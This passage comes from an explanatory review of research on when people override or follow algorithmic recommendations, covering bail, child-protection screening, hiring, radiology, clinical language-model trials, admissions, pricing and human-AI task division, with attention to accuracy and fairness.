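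This result and the finding that 90% of judges did worse than their tool can both be true, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues set the tool to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested how well it ranked defendants. The Wisconsin study tested the recommendations as they stood. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Since only about 5% of arrestees went on to a new violent crime, almost any rule that requires bail from more people will make more mistakes by that measure, even if it ranks people well. A more lenient cut-off might have made the Wisconsin algorithm competitive with the judge.

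Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. The model is now several generations old, and the researchers tested only one prompt, so this result is a poor guide to how current models would decide.

The researchers then concluded that the best way to combine the judge and the score was to show the judge the score only for people with high ratings on all three of its risk measures. Even this lowered the estimated error rate by only one percentage point.

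These results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. The final report to the county is Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

Larger benefits appear in studies without randomisation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of courts and agencies that had adopted risk tools. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, a court may adopt a tool as part of a wider reform that would have reduced incarceration anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

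### Call workers who saw the wrong score

The best evidence that people can override well comes from an accident involving a risk tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave the tool to its child-protection hotline staff, who decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The tool used government records to score each call's risk from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk calls.

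The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. In many cases, a database had returned zeros in place of real information about a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both these and the displayed scores. Creating such errors for an experiment would be unethical, because it would mean showing workers false information about children at risk.

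The researchers first checked that workers had not ignored the tool. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more. But workers changed which calls they investigated. They investigated 71% of the calls whose corrected score put them in the highest-risk category, up from 58% before the tool.

Workers also noticed many of the errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Even there, they still investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had placed in the highest-risk category by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls displayed in that category.

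The investigations suggest that the workers were right to distrust the low scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of those that should have scored higher, but in only 15% of the rest. This test has the same gap as the court studies, because no social worker visited the families whose calls the workers dismissed.

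The workers succeeded under favourable conditions. They had spoken with the caller and could look up the family's correct records, so they had the information they needed to notice when the tool treated a long history with child services as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after its arrival will be able to catch such errors.

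The study also defines a "wrong" score as one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, not one that failed to predict what happened to the child. Spotting a missing record is easier than spotting a family whose records are correct but misleading. A bail judge who overrides a properly calculated score is attempting the harder task of recognizing when correct records are misleading.

Overrides in Allegheny County also did not appear to increase racial inequality. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children. For calls in the highest-risk category, investigations increased for both groups, somewhat more for white children. The share of these calls that workers investigated did not appear to depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was.

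## Checking for gains in recruitment, hospitals and university admissions

In Allegheny County, researchers could recalculate the faulty scores and see when staff had been right to ignore them, but researchers can't make this check in most workplaces.

The conclusions researchers can draw therefore depend on the outcomes they can observe. Those who study recruitment usually know who reached a shortlist, received a message or earned a high rating, but not who became a good employee, so they can detect changes in disparities but not in accuracy. Studies of hospital tools range from counts of how often doctors agree with the software to trials that follow patients' health. In university admissions, researchers can test only whether a score changes the decision.

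### Why a balanced shortlist may not lead to balanced hiring

Some technology companies try to hire more women by putting more of them on shortlists, partly because US law prohibits hiring quotas. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that managers can hire mostly men from a balanced shortlist even when they ignore gender, so this outcome does not by itself show that they are biased.

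Suppose 70 men and 30 women, equally able on average, apply for ten jobs. A tool shortlists the ten men and ten women with the highest scores. These are the top seventh of the men but the top third of the women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. A manager then hires the ten people on the shortlist she thinks are best. If she uses the same criteria as the tool, she will hire seven men and three women, just as she would have from an unbalanced list. If her criteria are unrelated to the tool's, the women's lower scores will not affect her choices, and she will hire about five of each.

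Parasurama and Ipeirotis measured how similar the criteria are in practice, using 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict which applicants passed the first screening and another to predict which of those passed the first interview. The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), probably because technical skills are easier to judge from a résumé.

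They then simulated a rule requiring equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the first interview. In engineering, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. The rule still raised women's share, but about half of the increase was lost at the first interview.

No company tried this rule in the study, and the simulation assumes that managers would not change their behaviour in response. Both models also use only the résumé and the job description, so they leave out what managers learn in interviews. The real criteria may therefore be less similar than estimated, which would make the rule more effective.

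When the tool and the manager use similar criteria, the shortlist is also less useful for finding good employees, because the manager's assessment adds little to the tool's. The same happened when the doctor and the AI both relied on one laboratory result. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest a tool that shortlists men and women whom the manager would rate about equally. In their simulations, this led to the largest share of women among those hired, with little loss of quality. However, they had to generate artificial quality scores because the companies' data did not include job performance.

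### Changing the order of the candidates

A hiring website can also move women higher up the list without changing who is on it. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested this with 1,079 online participants and real profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Participants saw seven men and three women and picked four, in order of preference, to help with moving house, an event or shopping. Some saw the site's own ranking, which placed most of the women in the bottom half. Others saw a random order or a "fair" ranking, which gave women top places in proportion to their share of the site's workers.

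Compared with the site's ranking, the fair ranking raised the share of participants who put a woman first from 10% to 28% for moving, from 16% to 29% for events and from 21% to 28% for shopping. Women's share of all four choices rose by only 2.5 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking would matter most to employers who hire one person at a time. A random order produced at least half of the improvement in first choices, so much of the benefit came from dropping the original ranking.

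The effect also depended on the candidates, and was largest when the women ranked low but had profiles similar to the men's. The women gained less from a higher position when the men had completed many more tasks, since participants could still see the difference. Participants already chose the women about as often as the men when the women had the stronger profiles.

Some participants also followed their own ideas about fairness, for example by knowingly favouring one gender for one job and making up for it in another. Nobody was hired and every participant received the same 15-cent bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the fair ranking led to better or worse hires.

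### Recruiters who can skip the recommendations

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them a list of 100 recommended people, which they can check or skip.

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men contacted, so a ratio of 1 means that recruiters contacted women and men at the same rate.

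| Who would receive or received a message | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The tool's top recommendations, if recruiters contacted them all | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, people from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people from the recruiter's own later searches | 0.88 |

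Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the tool together produce the fairest results. But the recruiters decided which lists to check, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, so it will be lower for a vacancy in a field with few women even if the recruiter treats everyone equally.

The tool's own recommendations can be used to estimate how much this matters. Their ratio was 0.71 for the vacancies whose lists recruiters checked and 0.70 for all vacancies, so it must have been about 0.68 for those whose lists they skipped. The two groups therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters did anything. The difference in the final results was 0.04, so recruiters' choice of which lists to check could explain most of it.

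A comparison within the checked vacancies avoids this problem. If recruiters had contacted all of the tool's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.71, but among the people they chose from the list it was 0.79. Departing from the tool's ranking therefore reduced the disparity. The reason is unclear, because recruiters cannot see names, photos or gender in the search results. Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, so it cannot rule out that the recruiters may have passed over better candidates.

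### Showing evaluators an AI score

The algorithm at Jobindex favoured men, but a tool that treats men and women alike could correct a bias in the people who use it. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested this in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, while recruiting for a real web developer job in the US. They asked 507 people in the technology industry, most with hiring experience, to rate applicants from 0 to 100. Each evaluator read the interview answers and short profiles of two men and two women, and knew that the ratings would help decide who advanced.

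One group of evaluators saw the applicants' first names and rated men 2.9 points higher than women on average (p = 0.03). A second group did not see the names and rated men and women about the same. A third group saw the names and the score that commercial AI software gave each applicant's answers. The software scored men and women about equally, and this group rated men only 1.1 points higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

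The evidence that the scores closed the gap is weaker than this suggests. The change in the gap in average ratings could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The change was statistically significant only near the top of the distribution, which contains the people employers are likely to hire, and among evaluators who believed men are better web developers. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points below similar men without the scores and 0.6 points below with them. Avery and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but its result fits the idea that information helps when unequal treatment comes from beliefs.

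Showing evaluators the AI scores, which averaged 31, lowered their average rating from 73 to 56, about 40% of the way to the AI average. Only 8% of ratings were within five points of the AI's. Evaluators were more likely to rate below the AI score for women than for men. Nobody measured how well the applicants could do the job, so the experiment does not show whether evaluators should have moved further or whether their ratings became more accurate.

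The tool also affected who applied. Before the evaluations, Avery and colleagues invited 726 interested people to complete a written interview, and told some that AI would assess it and others that a hiring team would. Among people told that AI would assess it, the share of women who completed the interview was 18 percentage points higher, up from 52%, and the share of men was 13 points lower, down from 60%. Combined with the change in ratings, this raised women's share of applicants near the top tenth by 7.7 points, to about 2.6 times its level without AI. An employer that looked only at its recruiters' decisions would miss part of this effect.

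### Following a tool that favours one group

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied what happens when the tool treats groups unequally. In their experiment, 528 US participants chose three of five men to interview for a job. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with equally good CVs. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded cases where participants picked him. In the remaining cases, participants had to favour one group by two to one.

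Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. The next table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 50% | 49% |
| Usually White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
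| Usually the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

A low opinion of the tool did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when it recommended only candidates from the other group.

Following the AI did not make these participants less accurate, because the four candidates were equally good. A person with four minutes and no reason to prefer one candidate may sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, so the bias was hard to notice. A recruiter who sees hundreds might detect it.

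Under these conditions, the experiment shows how full adoption can do harm. When the tool recommended only White candidates, someone who always followed it would have favoured them every time. Overrides reduced this to 90%, which made the decisions fairer without making them less accurate. Training people to follow the tool more would have increased the disparity without any benefit. With the scores that Avery and colleagues used, the same training would probably have helped women.

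An employer therefore needs to know how a tool treats different groups before trying to reduce overrides. A slightly biased tool may still be an improvement if the people who use it are more biased. Avery and colleagues estimate that their software would have left women worse represented than they were without AI only if it had been substantially biased against them. But this estimate assumes that evaluators would give the scores the same weight even if those scores favoured men.

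### Radiologists looking for blood clots

Agarwal and colleagues' controlled experiment with chest X-rays found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how radiologists use a tool in their everyday work that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that is often fatal without treatment. A US hospital system introduced the tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

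The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. False alarms are common when a condition is rare, so this difference does not show that radiologists distrust the alerts.

Suppose 150 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a clot. According to a meta-analysis that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, tools of this kind detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of patients without one. Such a tool would flag 132 patients with a clot and 119 without. A radiologist who made no mistakes would accept only 53% of its alerts but 98% of its negative results.

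Radiologists rejected 30% of the alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Knowing the tool's accuracy at this hospital would help to show which. If the tool was no more accurate than in the example, radiologists who rejected only 12% of alerts were accepting many false alarms. If 90% of its alerts were correct, the change was probably an improvement.

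A laboratory study by Dratsch and colleagues shows that the second explanation is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists in the study rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

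In the hospital system, radiologists still differed widely after years of using the tool. Some rejected half of its alerts, while others accepted nearly all. Women were six percentage points less likely than men to reject an alert, and experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who moved their cursor over about a quarter of the alerts to inspect them agreed with the tool most often (91%). Those who inspected very few and those who inspected almost half both agreed 81% of the time, possibly for different reasons. The former may have ignored the alerts, while the latter may have checked them and found errors.

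Repeat scans offer some evidence about whether the radiologist or the tool was right, but it is hard to interpret. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and they were probably not typical. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not found, neither found one in 54% of the repeat scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have dissolved after treatment. When a radiologist had rejected an alert, none of the repeat scans produced the same disagreement. Either the radiologist now saw a clot or the tool no longer flagged one, and these possibilities support opposite conclusions about the first scan.

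Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospital system introduced the tool, although the number of scans rose by 16%. The average time from order to diagnosis was stable at 3.6 hours. For patients with a clot, it rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the tool moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue. These comparisons over time cover a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic, so they cannot isolate the tool's effect. The main results compare doctors, not groups of patients, so they do not show whether the tool changed disparities in care.

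### Doctors who consult language models

Trials with written cases can measure accuracy directly because the researchers know the right answers. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it gained very little of the possible improvement.

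*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a larger benefit. The 46 physicians in the experiment answered 71% of questions correctly by themselves and 83% after seeing a language model's answer. They changed their answers for the better almost five times as often as for the worse.

The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. The next table shows how they responded when their first answer differed from the model's.

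| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was wrong and they were right | 8% | 65% |

With a supporting source, physicians followed the model more but were worse at telling good advice from bad. The difference between how often they switched to the model's answer when it was right and when it was wrong fell from 26 percentage points to 12. On these figures, the extra switching still improves accuracy if the model is right in more than 57% of the disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right. Supporting sources were not assigned at random, so the answers that had them may also have been more convincing for other reasons.

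Other results are less encouraging. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which a language model's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8) and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points. Both gains could be due to chance.

Some studies compare doctors' plans with official guidelines rather than with a correct diagnosis. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines on their own and 70% after reading an AI's advice. In specialist cases, adherence rose from 30% to 60%. But the physicians' lapses were mostly omitted tests and treatments, not unsafe proposals. Doctors often spread tests over several visits or skip those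 that are unlikely to help, while an AI can simply list every test. Higher adherence therefore does not show that patients would be better off.

### A trial with patients in Kenya

A trial at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya did measure what happened to patients. The 103 clinicians were clinical officers, who are not doctors but provide much of the country's primary care. Half used a medical records system in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, checked their notes as they typed and flagged possible mistakes. They could ignore its warnings. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026), a US radio station, that the tool had helped her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed, and that a specialist later confirmed it.

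According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the trial included 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the tool found that its users wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatments. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers ran the trial, also reports better decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes.

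One reason may be that treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients without the tool, which left little room for improvement. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 4,850 patients in each group, chance could move the difference by almost 0.6 percentage points in either direction. The tool could therefore have prevented nearly a fifth of treatment failures, or caused an even larger number of additional failures, without the trial detecting it. The real uncertainty is greater because patients who saw the same clinician are likely to have had similar results.

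### Two scores for the same university applicant

Admissions officers weigh grades against essays, an applicant's background and the university's priorities. No later event, such as treatment failure in medicine, shows whether a particular decision was correct. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, therefore asked only whether an algorithm's score affects the decision.

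They ran their experiment at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. After the university stopped requiring standardised tests, it gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on past admission rates for applicants with similar records. The score was meant to help officers decide which applications to read first and to keep them from overlooking strong candidates. The university did not use it to admit or reject anyone automatically.

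Because deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, Lee and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate but trained on slightly different historical data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The officers did not see the other score or any warning about uncertainty, so the experiment tested the effect of the score itself, not the effect of telling people how uncertain it was.

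Applicants who happened to get the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the two models disagreed substantially. By contrast, the randomly assigned advice in the South Korean pension experiment changed people's choices. The admissions officers may have been harder to influence because they had essays and recommendation letters to read, and long experience judging them.

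This result is reassuring for applicants, because their chances did not depend on which of two equally good models the university used. A more accurate model cannot improve decisions if officers do not respond to its scores. However, the score only predicted what earlier officers would have decided, so following it closely would have reproduced past decisions, including any unfair ones.

The experiment also does not rule out that the algorithm influenced decisions. Both models gave similar scores to many applicants, and officers may have used the scores to decide where to spend their time. To find out whether the tool changed who got in or reduced any disparities, the university would have to compare these decisions with those officers made on similar applications without a score.

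## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

If officers ignore its score, the university in the admissions experiment could train them, reward them for following it, redesign the score or leave them alone. The best choice depends on why they ignore the score.

| Why people override the tool | What to try | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They have mistaken beliefs about the tool, themselves or the candidates | Information or feedback | They may not use it |
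| Their tastes or personal incentives conflict with the organisation's aims | Changed incentives or less discretion | They may also stop correcting the tool's errors |
| They have useful private information | Keep overrides | Careless overrides continue too |

Most offices probably have more than one of these causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a rule that stops one recruiter from acting on a dislike of women also stops a colleague from acting on a damning reference.

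### Telling people how good the tool is

Information is easy to provide, but it often has little effect on what people do. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, learning the AI's accuracy had almost no effect on how people used its advice. The managers studied by Dargnies and colleagues, however, became more willing to delegate to an algorithm when they learned their own scores.

A fact-checking experiment suggests why information about oneself may matter more. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 US participants to each judge 30 statements as true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. They knew the estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements given an 80% chance were true. They also saw the right answer after each judgement.

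Participants still made too little use of the AI. Whenever it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by simply following it. They were also overconfident, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that participants gave the AI's information about the right weight but gave their own impressions too much.

The radiologists who read chest X-rays seemed to make a different mistake, giving the AI's predictions much too little weight. An employer should therefore find out which belief is wrong before paying for training. Seeing the right answers one at a time did not correct the fact-checkers' overconfidence, so a summary that compares a person's total score with the tool's may be more useful.

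### Showing people how biased the tool is

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that shows how strongly an AI favours one racial group. They asked 48 US adults without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates with realistic criminal records. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and charts. The researchers simulated the AI and made its recommendations right exactly half the time, so following them could not improve accuracy.

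Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with recommendations and 11 with charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

The different numbers of decisions could explain this result. The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so any chance difference counted as bias. With four candidates from each group, one extra mistake creates a gap of 25 points. By my calculation from the binomial distribution, unbiased people who are right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27 points after eight decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. The observed gaps were no larger. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but their results are what one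 would expect if the charts had no effect.

The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with charts, but this may not mean that the charts also improved these decisions. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if a group is right 60% of the time, more than half of its denials must be correct. The 45% is an average of individual percentages, which are very unreliable for people who denied parole to only one or two candidates. A fairer test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and record which group each person favoured. The charts also lowered participants' ratings of how easy the system was to use, from 76 to 65 out of 100.

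### Letting people adjust the output

People may accept a tool more readily if they keep some control over it. When Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts in a 2018 study, more people used the algorithm, but their adjustments made its forecasts less accurate (described in Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*).

Normann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pricing game with 300 participants in Germany. Each participant ran one of two competing firms. In every round, 60 simulated customers, who would pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper firm or split equally if the prices matched. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120. A firm that undercut its rival by charging 3 earned 180 that round but risked a price war.

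The algorithm started at a price of 4 and dropped to 1 if the rival undercut it. It returned to 4 only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. At the start of each of five games, some participants could hand all pricing to the algorithm, while others could ask for recommendations and override them. A third group had no algorithm. Since all 60 customers normally bought, the average profit per firm was about 30 times the market price.

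| | Share who adopted the algorithm | Average market price | Approximate profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 2.77 | 83 |
| Full outsourcing | 53% | 2.95 | 89 |
| Recommendations | 82% | 2.21 | 66 |

The right to override made the algorithm much more popular but left firms worse off than having no algorithm. When both firms adopted the algorithm, they earned 120 each under outsourcing, where they could not override it, and only 69 each with recommendations, where they could. Participants often refused to charge 1 when the algorithm recommended it, which prolonged the price wars.

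Outsourcing had its own problem, because a firm that outsourced earned an average of 57 against a human rival, who earned 95. In about a third of these pairings, the rival repeatedly undercut the algorithm, even though the rival would have earned more by cooperating steadily. Fewer participants outsourced over time, and by the last game prices were highest among participants who had no algorithm.

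The firms profited by keeping prices high, so the overrides that hurt them saved their customers money. Overrides also do unusual harm in this game because one firm's deviation changes what the other does next, whereas a recruiter's mistaken override affects one vacancy. Still, the experiment suggests that partial control shouldn't be judged by how many people adopt the tool. An employer that wants the extra acceptance could cap the adjustments, for example by letting recruiters move a score by no more than five points.

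### Scrutiny and rewards

Information and control do little to change the decisions of a recruiter who knows the tool is right but prefers a different decision. Public scrutiny can change such a person's incentives, but it can also increase agreement with a tool without improving results. Angelova and colleagues conclude this because they found that judges detained more defendants before judicial elections, yet the rate of misconduct barely changed. A change that affects only high-risk defendants might be too small to show up in that rate, but the additional detentions definitely harmed the people detained.

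Scrutiny can also make people rely less on a tool, as it did with the freelancers in Almog's experiment. Employers may therefore do better to review outcomes than to publish how often workers agree with the tool.

Rewards for good outcomes can make tastes matter less. Take the recruiter whose reluctance to hire women is worth $6,000 to him, which raises his threshold from 50% to 80%. If a bonus makes the company's results count k times as much to him, the threshold becomes:

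50% + $6,000 ÷ ($20,000 × k)

Doubling the stakes lowers the threshold to 65%. He would then reject 30 of the 100 recommended women in the earlier example instead of 60, and the company's expected cost would fall from $180,000 to $45,000. The threshold approaches 50% as the stakes rise but never reaches it.

This calculation assumes that the bonus depends on both kinds of mistake. If it depended only on the performance of hires, which the employer can see, he would be penalized for hiring a woman who fails but not for rejecting one who would have succeeded.

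### Recommendations designed for their users

A designer can change what the tool recommends instead of trying to change the user. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in their 2024 paper with an online hiring game, in which 1,083 participants each made hiring decisions about 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Either the job or the personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

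One tool made the most accurate recommendations possible from personality type, which meant rejecting type A applicants and hiring everyone else. Another was designed on the assumption that people would hire every engineer whatever it recommended, so its recommendations were based only on the sales and communications applicants. Most type E applicants in that group were bad, so the tool recommended rejecting both A and E.

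| | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate tool | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Tool designed for its users | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Someone who followed every recommendation would do no better with the second tool than with the first. Participants made better decisions with the second tool because they knew when to ignore it, such as when it recommended rejecting an engineer. An employer that compared the tools by their own accuracy, or by how often people agreed with them, would have chosen the wrong one.

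The approach depends on people understanding the tool. Of the 961 participants who were given a tool and an explanation of how it worked, 376 got at least one question about it wrong. The benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly. A more complicated tool that sometimes made no recommendation should have been the best for a perfectly rational user, but participants got 80.1% right with it, slightly less than with the simpler design.

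The researchers also knew exactly what their participants knew, which an employer rarely does. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from decisions that people made without a tool. The algorithm would look for cases in which people tend to choose wrongly and recommend the other choice. This assumes that people are more willing to take advice when they would otherwise be wrong, which may not be true of overconfident people.

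### When withholding information helps

A designer may get better decisions by telling the user less. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves that this can happen when the user has useful private information but preferences that differ from the organisation's.

Suppose 30 of 60 candidates would do well in a job. The company wants to hire anyone with more than a 50% chance of doing well, but the recruiter is more cautious and requires 67%. He phones former employers, and the calls point to the right decision 80% of the time. A tool can pick out 20 "strong" candidates, of whom 18 would do well, compared with 12 of the other 40.

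| What the tool reveals | Correct decisions out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 |
| All 20 strong candidates | 46 |
| Ten of the strong candidates, chosen at random | 49 |

Without the tool, the recruiter follows the calls. If the tool reveals all the strong candidates, he hires them and gets 18 decisions right. He rejects the other 40 whatever the calls show, because even a good call raises their chance only to 63%. That is high enough for the company to want them hired, but not for him. He gets 28 of these 40 decisions right, for a total of 46. If the tool reveals only ten strong candidates, the remaining 50 look promising enough for a good call to persuade him. He gets nine of the ten and 40 of the 50 right, for a total of 49.

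The company could not solve this by making the decisions itself, because hiring the strong candidates and rejecting the rest also gives 46. In Xu's model, the best tool for such a user gives as much information as possible in one direction and limits it in the other. Full information is best if the tool is either too weak to sway the user or so strong that the user and the organisation nearly always agree.

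Deliberate vagueness is hard to defend to the people it affects. Nine of the ten strong candidates whom the tool does not reveal would do well, but the recruiter will reject about two of those nine after a misleading call. The recruiter may also object to a tool that steers him. Xu's model assumes that he knows how the tool works and updates his beliefs correctly. If the company hid the rule and he discovered it, he might stop trusting even the accurate labels. Xu leaves it to future experiments to test whether users would notice such a strategy and lose trust.

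McLaughlin and Spiess were open with their participants, but their better tool raises a similar problem. It recommended rejecting type E engineers, all of whom were good. An employer might struggle to explain that recommendation to a rejected applicant.

### Automating the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues propose a method that does not require knowing why people misuse advice. It starts with V(x), the probability that a person judges a case correctly after seeing the AI give it a chance of x. By itself, a calibrated AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone when:

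the larger of x and 1 − x > V(x)

In the fact-checking experiment, this rule gives the following results for three of the AI's estimates.

| AI's estimate that a statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

Economists call V a sufficient statistic, because the designer needs no other information about human behaviour to choose the best system. This holds only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see, not on its wording or which other cases the system sends them. The researchers used V to predict the accuracy of several designs.

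| Design | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who always see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

They then tested five designs on new participants, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Most of the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate in the uncertain cases made no detectable difference. When people had to make every decision, a signal with three levels, like a traffic light, did about as well as exact estimates.

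The best division of work between people and AI changes as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people should still handle a substantial but much smaller share of statements, and that combining people and AI would be barely more accurate than using the AI alone.

Recruiters may have more to add than these fact-checkers did, because interviews and phone calls can give them information that no database contains. An employer would need to estimate V for its own staff, and to do so separately for men and women if it wanted to know how automation would affect fairness. It would also need cases with known outcomes, but outcomes are rarely known for rejected candidates.

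### Reviewing overrides and restricting who can make them

A milder limit is to require a second person to approve each override. The recruiter who randomly overrides 20 of 100 recommendations from a tool that is right 80% of the time ends up with 68 correct decisions. If a reviewer approves 75% of correct overrides and 25% of mistaken ones, three of the recruiter's four corrections and four of the 16 mistakes go through, so the number of correct decisions rises to 79.

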